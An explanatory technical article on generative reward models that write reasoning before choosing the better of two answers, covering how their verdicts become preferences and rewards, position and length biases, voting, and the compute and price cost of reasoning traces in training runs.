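# Generative reward models as judges: written reasoning, transparency and inference cost

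## Scalar reward models and generative judges

A reward model rates or compares a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to give better ones. Most reward models return only a number. A generative reward model is itself a language model. It takes in a question and two answers, writes out some reasoning about them, and ends with a letter, usually A or B, for the better answer. The reasoning may make the choice more accurate, and people can read it. But every word of it uses computing power, and a training run can require millions of comparisons, so researchers disagree about when the reasoning is worth writing.

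### Why training on preferences needs a reward model

Nobody can write a program that checks whether an answer is helpful or tactful, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and preference training builds on that ability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games, which can take thousands of hours of practice. Having a person rate all of it would have been far too expensive, so they showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a function that predicted those choices and trained the system on the function's output. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

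In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to OpenAI's GPT-3. Paid labellers first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. They then ranked the model's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model, known as the policy, towards higher scores. Because the reward model replaces the labellers in this step, its mistakes directly affect what the policy learns.

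A reward model is trained on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The answer labelled as better correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The other is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement".

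Labels are often matters of opinion, unlike the factual one here, and so are noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models reach at most 60 to 70% accuracy on older sets of human preferences, because the people who labelled them disagreed with one another.

### The scalar reward model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer normally turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers add a small layer that turns the state at the end of the text into a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this design as the most common one. The model reads the prompt and one answer in a single pass and outputs a score. A second pass scores the other answer.

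Getting from two scores to a prediction takes a formula, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength *p*, a positive number, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *s*, this becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

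The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win. Training makes the labelled preferences as probable as possible under the model by minimising the average of −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) over all comparisons.

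Liu and colleagues ran the Schrödinger's cat answers through a public reward model, which gave the correct answer 4.48 and the answer with the wrong word 4.47. Under the formula, the correct answer wins with probability σ(0.01), or 0.5025, which is almost a coin toss. A third answer, which repeated the error and added a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", scored 4.66. The correct answer beats this one with probability σ(−0.18), or about 0.46. If this pair appeared in training, the loss would be about 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, and the update would raise the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one's.

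A reader cannot tell from the score of 4.66 why the model gave it. Liu and colleagues attribute it to length, but they did so by comparing the answers and drawing on their knowledge of physics. Someone with only the scores could not tell whether the model missed the error or detected it but gave more weight to the extra clause. The score is also not high or low in itself. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between scores carry information. Two very bad answers can differ in score by as much as two excellent ones.

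### The generative judge

Now take an invented comparison. A user asks how many days there are from 28 February to 2 March 2024. Answer A is "Two days", followed by a friendly paragraph on how to count dates. Answer B is "Three", and that is all. A generative judge might produce this:

> 2024 is a leap year, so February has 29 days. Counting on from the 28th: 29 February, 1 March, 2 March. That makes three days. Answer A explains its method clearly but skips 29 February, so its result is wrong. Answer B is terse but correct. Verdict: B

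The text before the verdict is the reasoning trace, which papers also call a rationale, a critique or a chain of thought. The final B is the verdict token. The judge generates both one token at a time, like any language model, so the verdict token's probabilities depend on the trace before it. A judge can also skip the trace and output the letter immediately, which is called a direct verdict.

A reader can check the reasoning in this trace with a calendar, whereas a score of 4.66 comes with no reasoning to check. However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the verdict, since a model could choose B for some other reason and still write a sensible paragraph about leap years.

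A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, which is called pointwise judging. Generative judges mostly work pairwise, comparing two answers in one prompt, though some use both methods. For example, the judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), built to help train a language model for Indian languages, scores each answer for helpfulness and then ranks the two.

Papers in this field use terms inconsistently. *RightDiff* (2026) uses "LLM-as-a-judge" only for ordinary language models prompted to compare answers, and "generative reward model" for models that write a judgment before giving a preference. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) calls both prompted and specially trained models generative reward models. "Generative judge" covers all of them, and where training matters, it is simplest to say whether the judge was specially trained.

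### How language models became judges

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply, and asked it to choose (A) or (B). They used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as the label, and produced 182,831 comparisons this way. In a variant, the model reasoned step by step before choosing, which made the larger models markedly more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons. The researchers then trained a scalar model on the judge's labels and human labels for helpfulness, and this model, rather than the judge, rewarded the policy.

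Six months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 and other models to grade chatbots. The prompt told the model to act as an impartial judge, compare the two answers, explain itself briefly, ignore length and order, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. Many later judges use some version of this prompt. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

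The same experiments also found biases that remain a problem in the field. When two very similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated an answer as better about nine times in ten when it was padded with a reworded copy of its own list. Zheng and colleagues also listed explainability as an advantage of such judges because they give explanations along with scores. They gave an example but did not test whether the explanations accurately accounted for the verdicts.

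Specialised judges soon followed. *FairJudge* (2026) dates several to 2023, including PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. According to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), such judges learned from crowdsourced preferences or from verdicts written by GPT-4.

In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues set out to replace the scalar reward model outright. They trained a small Llama model as a judge on the preference labels that would normally train a scalar model, in one version with direct verdicts and in another with reasoning traces. In one of their examples, the traces make it easy to see where the trained and untrained models differ. A user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. Answer A names a dolphin and a shark, and answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained model praised B for its detail and chose it. The trained judge wrote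 that the user had asked for two animals and B had given three, and chose A.

### Training methods and tests

A few technical terms come up constantly in this research.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. For a judge, an example output can be only a verdict token or a full trace with its verdict.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse output. It makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model.

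*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces a group of answers to the same prompt and each answer receives a reward. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all receive the same reward. This is a practical problem for judges because they choose between only two verdicts. When the Indic model's judge was trained, every sample in the group picked the same side 78% of the time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that rewarding well-calibrated scores as well as correct rankings preserved a learning signal.

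*Out-of-distribution testing* measures how a model performs on a different kind of data from its training data. Mahan and colleagues, for instance, trained judges on a large collection of general instructions, then tested them on unused pairs from that collection and on a separate benchmark.

That separate benchmark was RewardBench, one of four that recur in this literature. All four mainly measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the answer labelled as better.

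- RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons covering ordinary chat, trickier chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can verify, such as a bug in the other answer's code. Guessing scores 50%.
- RewardBench 2 is its harder successor. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and in nearly every case set one good answer against three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Models do about 20 points worse on it than on the original.
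- RM-Bench tests whether a judge catches small errors and resists attractive presentation. Each right and each wrong answer comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which makes nine pairings per prompt. When the wrong answer had the more appealing style, even a leading scalar model of 2024 got 46.6%, worse than guessing.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. Tan and colleagues present every pair to a generative judge in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong.

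Scores from 2024 are badly out of date. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on JudgeBench that year. By June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) was reporting 85.2% on JudgeBench, 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench, using newer and stronger underlying models. The benchmarks are still in use, and *RM-OPD* (2026), from October, uses all four.

### When a judge should reason

Designers of generative judges must decide when the judge should write out its reasoning. One option is to do so before every verdict. The argument for this is that hard comparisons depend on details, such as a skipped leap day or one wrong word, which a judge is more likely to catch if it works step by step.

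A generative judge can also skip written reasoning entirely and give only its verdict. A single-token verdict takes little compute, and a judge trained on enough labelled comparisons may not need to write out its reasons to get the answer right.

A judge can also reason only on doubtful comparisons, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose in *CAMEL*. Their judge first gives a direct verdict. If the probabilities of A and B are far apart, that verdict stands; if they are close, the judge reconsiders in writing before giving its final verdict. Zhu and colleagues argue that many comparisons are easy and that a full written judgment on those wastes tokens.

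## How a written judgment becomes a preference

A scalar reward model's preference is the difference between two scores. A generative judge writes a paragraph of reasoning and a letter indicating the better answer, but the letter can change if the judge is run again on the same two answers. To get a preference, a developer therefore has to decide how many times to run the judge and what to read from each run.

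### One judgment, token by token

A judgment starts with a prompt, *x*, which contains the instructions, the user's question and both answers. Zhu and colleagues instruct the judge to first eliminate any answer that is harmful, inaccurate or off-topic, and then prefer the more complete and helpful one. They also instruct it to give its verdict as a letter in double square brackets, so that a program can find it.

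The judge then writes its reasoning trace *J*, the tokens w_1 to w_T, and the verdict token *v*. It draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it drew gives the probability of the whole judgment:

P(J, v | x) = ∏ P(w_t | x, w_<t) · P(v | x, J)

Here *t* runs from 1 to T, and w_<t means the tokens before position *t*. The last factor, P(v | x, J), is the probability of the verdict given this trace. A direct verdict has no trace, so only P(v | x) remains.

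A setting called temperature controls how randomly the judge picks each token. At zero, the judge always picks the most probable token, so in principle it writes the same trace every time. That makes the verdict repeatable, but it still comes from only one of the many traces the judge could have written.

### Averaging over traces

In the leap-day comparison, answer A ("Two days") is wrong and answer B ("Three") is right. Suppose a weak judge leaves out 29 February in 70% of its traces and then gives A a probability of 0.99. In the other 30%, it includes the leap day and gives A a probability of 0.02.

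The judge's preference is the average over all the traces it might write, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(v | x) = Σ_J P(J | x) · P(v | x, J)

The averaged preference for A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. A single run of the judge gives either 0.99 for A or 0.98 for B, so the judge appears almost certain in both cases. The verdict margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B, would be 4.6 or 3.9 after a single trace, but it is only 0.84 for the averaged preference.

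Researchers estimate the sum by sampling, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different traces of a hundred tokens, too many to compute it exactly. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to check solutions to mathematics problems one at a time by writing a trace and then answering Yes or No. By default, they sampled 32 traces per solution and averaged the probability of Yes. In one example, the solution gives 3x/2 − 23/2 where the correct expression is 3x/2 − 13. In the trace they print, the model finds the error and answers No, but the average probability of Yes was 0.438. Fourteen near-certain Yes answers out of 32 would give that average, so it seems that the model missed the error in almost half the traces.

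After a judge writes out its reasoning, nearly all the probability can fall on one verdict token. Xu (2026) observed this in *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of judges that check claims against evidence and choose between four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. The judges often picked a side when the evidence was mixed. To check whether "conflicting" had been a close second in those cases, Xu looked at the token probabilities of one judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which filled in a reasoning field before its verdict field. In 57 cases where this judge wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" was never among the twenty most probable tokens. Across all 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998.

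Xu argues that the prose already contains the decision by the time the model reaches the verdict field, and that the token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it". In the sample judgment on the leap-day question, for example, the prose calls B "terse but correct" just before the verdict letter.

The verdicts were unstable despite these near-perfect probabilities. Xu also had verdicts from the same model on another company's servers, with the same prompt and no deliberate randomness, and the two sets differed on 62 of the 279 claims. The probe covers one model on a fact-checking task, so the figures may not hold for judges that compare two answers. But the mechanism should apply wherever the conclusion appears in the trace before the verdict token.

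### Majority votes

A developer who cannot see token probabilities can still count letters. In a majority vote, the judge produces several judgments of the same comparison and the commonest verdict wins. If each judgment is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a majority of *k* votes (*k* odd) is right with probability

Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k,

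where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* votes out of *k*.

The weak judge returns A, the wrong answer, in about 70% of its judgments. The chances of three, four and five As in five votes are roughly 0.31, 0.36 and 0.17, so the majority verdict is A about 84% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever most of the traces conclude, so here it lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 30% with one judgment to 16% with five and 10% with nine. If the judge had included the leap day in 70% of its traces, five votes would have raised its accuracy on this comparison from 70% to 84%.

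Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that taking several votes from the same judge can help or hurt. Their judges decided whether a long piece of AI work met a single stated requirement. On coding tasks, nine votes improved five of the six judges by 0.6 to 4.0 points, and most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. The sixth, gpt-oss-120b, gained 0.6 points with three votes but scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

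Peng and colleagues traced the decline to the one-fifth of requirements that this judge usually got wrong. On those requirements, a single judgment was right 10.5% of the time, a majority vote of three 6.5%, and a majority vote of seven 2.4%. They selected these requirements using the same nine runs, which accounts for some of this decline, but the drop in the overall score does not depend on that selection.

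Voting tends to help on average because a usable judge is right more often than not on most comparisons. For the judges that Mahan and colleagues trained on general instructions, 32 votes added 1.6 points on held-out pairs from the training collection and 3.8 points on RewardBench.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so polling several models instead of one does not eliminate shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for correlated votes, ten such judges are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56. Mixed panels of leading and open-weight models did best.

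A vote can also overrule a model that is correct. Xu examined 27 cases in which a panel of three models wrongly took a side on mixed evidence. In 13 of them, one model had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. In the other 14, all three wrongly took a side.

### What to read from a judge

The same judge can appear uncertain or confident depending on what a developer reads from it. For the weak judge on the leap-day question, the options compare as follows.

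| Reading | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled verdict | One trace | A in 70% of runs, B in 30% |
| Verdict-token probability | One trace, token probabilities | P(A) is 0.99 or 0.02 |
| Average verdict-token probability | Many traces, token probabilities | P(A) close to 0.70 |
| Vote share | Many traces | Share of A close to 0.70 |

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the verdict-token probability, because the same letter can come from a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Sampling therefore loses real information when the judge gives its verdict directly. It may lose little when the judge writes a reasoning trace first, since in Xu's probe the probability after the trace was almost exactly 1.

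Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and some probability goes to tokens that express no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* therefore adds up the probabilities of the tokens for each verdict and divides each sum by the total for both verdicts. Some commercial services reveal only the twenty most probable tokens, so the total can be incomplete.

When a judge gives scores, the developer can also compare answers by the mean of each score distribution. Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 9. For the first answer, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8. For the second, it assigns 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 6. If the developer uses only the most probable score, both answers get a 7 and tie. The means are 7.4 and 6.9, so the first answer wins if the developer compares those instead.

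*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking the mean of a judge's score distribution with taking its most probable score, across four judges and several kinds of prompt. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Most of the difference came from ties. On RewardBench, the most probable scores tied on 17% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those ties, the mean picked the better answer about 70% of the time. These figures are for judges that scored without reasoning first. Writing a reasoning trace before scoring narrows the distribution, so the mean adds less information.

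### Swapping the order

Many judges' choices depend on which answer is called A. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far their rate of choosing A departed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time.

A gap near zero does not rule out contradictions, because a judge may favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counted these contradictions. GPT-5.2 reversed its preference on 55.6% of pairs in one collection of long answers when the two answers swapped positions, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% of pairs in another.

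The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge in both orders and combine the results. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows how the two runs can separate the judge's preference from its bias. Its judges choose from five verdicts, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". If *q* is the judge's preference for a particular answer and *b* is its bias towards position A, the verdict is q + b when that answer is in position A. After the swap, the verdict is −q + b, because the answer is now in position B but the bias still favours position A. Half the difference between the two verdicts is therefore *q*, and half their sum is *b*. For example, if the judge gives a verdict of "A much better" and then a tie after the swap, both *q* and *b* equal 1. The method is only approximate near the ends of the scale, since verdicts can't go beyond +2 or −2.

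A developer who has only the verdict letters usually declares a tie when the two runs disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this rule raised Gemini Flash's overall score by 4.7 points. But it lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points on the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following comparisons. Those pairs had clear right answers, and the rule turned correct verdicts into ties.

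Averaging probabilities preserves more information than comparing verdicts. Suppose an answer has a 0.95 chance of winning when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other, so a rule that compares only verdicts would declare a tie, but the average is 0.675 and the answer wins. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, giving the judge a tie option and counting each tie as half a correct answer. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the two distributions before taking the most probable verdict.

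Ties can also mislead people testing for position bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges given two identical plain answers in both orders called a tie every time. The same judges had shown large order effects on pairs in which one answer displayed something that looked like citations, so a test with identical answers would have missed this bias.

### Reading the first token too soon

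Getting a verdict takes the least compute when the judge writes nothing. The developer compares the probabilities of A and B as the first token of the reply and takes the higher one. Software that blocks every token except the permitted verdicts does the same thing. Both methods always return a letter, even if the most likely first token was "Let's" or "Both".

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested five small judges on JudgeBench, LLMBar or both, using a prompt that ended by asking for exactly one character. They read each verdict both from the first-token probabilities and from the text the judge wrote when allowed up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if it had not finished.

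Judges varied widely in how often they failed to begin with a verdict. On JudgeBench, with X and Y as the verdict tokens, Llama-3.1-8B failed in at least one order of the two responses on 0.2% of pairs, and Phi-3.5-mini on 2.9%. The rates for Qwen3 were 34% (1.7B), 12% (4B) and 49% (8B). Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 32% when the verdict tokens were 1 and 2, and to zero on LLMBar, whose questions are shorter and less technical.

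The researchers pooled the 924 pairs on which a judge had not begun with a verdict in both orders. When the answers swapped places, the first-token reading reversed on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% for the verdict the judge gave when it could finish writing. In 827 of the 829 first-token reversals, the reading picked the first answer both times, so it mostly reflected position.

This changed measured accuracy by less than one point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and verdict tokens. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other, and on these hard pairs the judges scored close to 50% even after writing. Checking accuracy would therefore miss the problem, and testing for position bias would greatly exaggerate it.

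A judge may also change a verdict it gives in its first token. Villuri and colleagues took 300 pairs per judge for which the first token was a verdict and let the judge continue writing. Among the cases with a readable final verdict, Qwen3-4B switched to the other answer in 5.5%, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B in none.

The main result comes from one family of models, because Llama and Phi almost always began with a verdict. None of the judges had more than about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Still, the check that Villuri and colleagues recommend, reporting how often the judge's most probable first token is a verdict, needs only one pass over each prompt and no labels.

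### From preference to reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer the policy writes, and a pairwise judge gives only a preference between two. Mahan and colleagues bridge the gap by running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards. For each prompt they take a reference answer, for example one written by a person. If the judge prefers the policy's answer to the reference with probability *p*, the reward is

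log(p / (1 − p)).

A probability *p* of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.70 gives 0.85, and 0.99 gives 4.6. *p* can come from token probabilities or vote shares. A unanimous vote makes *p* equal to 1 and the reward infinite, so developers have to cap the reward.

A judge can look certain after a single trace, which also affects the reward. Suppose the policy wrote "Two days", the reference answer is "Three", and the weak judge compares them. Its averaged preference for the wrong answer, which rounds to 0.70, would give a reward of 0.84 when the unrounded value is used. A single trace would give a reward of either 4.6 or −3.9. Averaging many of these single-trace rewards would give about 2.05, more than twice the correct figure. The developer therefore has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

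Another method needs no reference answer. Group relative policy optimisation already generates several answers to each prompt, so the judge can compare them with each other. One baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has the judge compare every pair in the group and uses each answer's win rate as its reward. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven receives a reward of 0.71.

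A win rate measures only how an answer compares with the others in its group. If every comparison has a winner, the group's average is always 0.5, and the best of eight poor answers can receive as high a reward as the best of eight excellent ones. Win rates also hide circular preferences. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scalar scores can reproduce those preferences, and all three answers get the same win rate. Mahan and colleagues present generative judges as having the advantage of not assuming that each answer has a single underlying score, but turning the judges' preferences into rewards reintroduces that assumption.

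A developer can also use the verdicts as labels without first converting them to rewards, either for direct preference optimisation or to train a scalar reward model. Bai and colleagues did the latter for Constitutional AI.

Comparing every pair in a group of *n* answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. Running each pair in both orders doubles the count. *IRPM* (2026) gives the growth in comparisons as a reason to train generative judges that score each answer on its own.

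## What it costs to generate a judgment for every comparison

Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 judgments, and a training run repeats this for thousands of prompts. Whether a developer can practically generate a reasoning trace for each judgment depends on how much the trace adds to the computation, price and time, and these increases differ greatly. For a typical small judge, a 1,000-token trace adds about two-thirds to the arithmetic, more than quadruples the price, and can make a single judgment take a hundred times longer.

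### The cost formula

The number of tokens a judge processes is a simple product:

tokens = comparisons × orders × votes × (input tokens + generated tokens)

"Orders" is 1 if the judge sees each pair once and 2 if it also sees the answers swapped. "Votes" is the number of judgments sampled in each order. The input tokens are the prompt. The generated tokens are the trace and the verdict token, or only the verdict token for a direct verdict.

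A judge with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) might read a prompt of 1,500 tokens: 300 for the instructions and question, and 600 for each answer. It might then write a trace of 1,000 tokens, which is a realistic length. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of this size to reason at three levels of effort, and the judges' traces averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens.

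One judgment then uses 2,500 tokens, and five votes in each order use 25,000. But the formula counts input and generated tokens equally, even though generated tokens cost more.

### Why generated tokens cost more

All the input tokens are available at the start, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process them together in one pass through the model. That pass also gives the probabilities for the next token, which are enough for a direct verdict. A trace needs another pass for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 1,000-token trace takes about 1,000 passes, one after another.

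In every pass, the GPU must read the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. The 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so a pass takes at least 8 milliseconds and the whole trace at least 8 seconds. The same chip can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, and at that speed it would process the input in about 0.08 seconds. While generating a single trace, it leaves most of its capacity for arithmetic unused.

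Running many judgments at once, known as batching, makes better use of the GPU because each read of the parameters produces a token for every judgment in the batch. Memory limits the batch size, since the model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or 0.33 gigabytes for a finished judgment of 2,500 tokens. The parameters leave 64 gigabytes free on the A100, enough for about 190 judgments.

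Each pass now also has to read the stored results, so it takes about 33 milliseconds instead of 8, but it produces 190 tokens instead of one. The GPU needs at least 15 seconds to process the 190 prompts and another 33 to write the traces. A judge that gave direct verdicts would finish after the first 15 seconds. Real servers are slower than these theoretical limits, but the limits explain why batching greatly reduces the GPU time per trace without making any individual trace faster.

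### One judgment, five measures

Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, which is 16 billion operations for this judge. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prices of $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million generated tokens, a public rate for models of 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Measure | Direct verdict | With a 1,000-token trace | Increase |
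|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 24 trillion operations | 40 trillion operations | 1.67 times |
| Minimum GPU time, batch of 190 | 15 seconds | 48 seconds | About 3 times |
| Price of a million judgments | $60 | $260 | 4.3 times |
| Minimum time for one judgment alone | 0.08 seconds | 8 seconds | About 100 times |
| Generated tokens | 1 | 1,001 | About 1,000 times |

The price increase is fairly close to the increase in batched GPU time, as expected if commercial services run large batches. Larger commercial models can have a wider gap between the prices of input and generated tokens. Wan and colleagues list GPT-5-mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million generated tokens. At those rates, the same trace makes a judgment 6.3 times as expensive.

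In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much arithmetic three small Qwen3 models did on RewardBench, with and without reasoning. Reasoning mostly multiplied the arithmetic by 1.3 to 2.9, and by 4.3 in the worst case, when the smallest model judged the benchmark's reasoning questions. The average for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was 1.82, close to the worked example. Jayarao and colleagues describe this as little overhead, but the increase in price would be much larger. If a trace adds 82% to the tokens and generated tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the judgment costs about 5.1 times as much as one without reasoning.

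The choice of measure can also change which method looks more efficient. Jayarao and colleagues put seven worked examples in the prompt instead of letting the judge reason, which multiplied the 4-billion-parameter model's arithmetic by 8.2. But if every prompt starts with the same examples, a server can avoid most of the extra work by processing them once and reusing the result. It cannot reuse reasoning traces this way, because the judge has to write a new one each time.

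A developer who owns the hardware may pay much less than the public price. In *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026), a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs ran Qwen3-32B at 32,300 tokens a second. With the server's cost spread over five years, a million tokens cost about $0.20, compared with $0.52 from a cloud service. For a much larger Qwen model, the figures were $0.14 and $3.60. The three researchers work for Lenovo, which sells such servers, and their figures assume that the server has enough work to keep it busy. They tested general-purpose models, not judges. At cloud rates, reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the total price, compared with 77% for the trace in the worked example.

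### From one judgment to a training run

Suppose each training step uses 128 prompts and the policy generates eight answers to each, as is common with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge could score each answer alone, compare each answer with one fixed reference answer, or compare all eight answers with each other.

| Method | Judgments per prompt | Judgments per step | Tokens, one vote | Tokens, five votes |
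|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 8 | 1,024 | 1.9 million | 9.7 million |
| Each answer against a reference | 8 | 1,024 | 2.6 million | 12.8 million |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 3,584 | 9.0 million | 44.8 million |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 7,168 | 17.9 million | 89.6 million |

Scoring an answer alone takes fewer tokens per judgment because the prompt contains only one answer, so it has 900 tokens instead of 1,500.

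Over 1,200 steps, comparing all pairs in both orders takes 8.6 million judgments and 21.5 billion tokens. At small-judge prices, this costs about $2,200 with one vote and $11,200 with five, compared with $290 for scoring each answer once on its own. Direct verdicts on all pairs in both orders would cost about $520.

These sums are small by the standards of AI development. The delay can matter more, because the policy cannot learn from its answers until they have rewards. At the speed Wani and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B, one server would need 32 seconds per step to write the traces for individual scores, and 222 seconds to write them for all pairs in both orders. Over 1,200 steps, individual scores would take 11 hours and pairs would take 74.

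The gap between the number of pairs to compare and the number of answers to score widens as groups get larger. Going from eight answers to sixteen doubles the number of individual scores but more than quadruples the number of pairs.

### Comparing with one reference answer

A pairwise judge can compare each answer with one reference answer per prompt, as in Mahan and colleagues' method, instead of with every other answer. The number of judgments then grows only in proportion to the number of answers. The online retailer Shopee used this method to train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (*Each Prompt Matters*, Shopee LLM Team, 2025). The judge had only 8 billion parameters. It wrote out its criteria and evaluation, then declared one answer better or called a tie. CompassMax's answer received a reward of 1 if the judge found it at least as good as the reference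 and 0 if worse.

Checking each answer against a reference works only for prompts that have one. The reward is also only 0 or 1, so all the answers to a prompt often get the same reward, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. If each of eight answers has a 50% chance of matching the reference, this happens less than 1% of the time, but if the policy improves until the chance is 90%, it happens 43% of the time. Comparing the answers with each other avoids the problem, because some answers nearly always win more often than others, but it takes 3.5 times as many judgments.

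The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also describes a way to avoid judging each pair in both orders. Beam's developers compared the policy's answers with an anchor answer, and for each prompt they fixed which of the two came first. A judge that favours the first position then favours either all of the policy's answers to that prompt or none of them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a bias that affects every answer equally cancels out. This works only to the extent that the bias is equal. A judge that follows position only when the two answers are close in quality would still distort the rewards.

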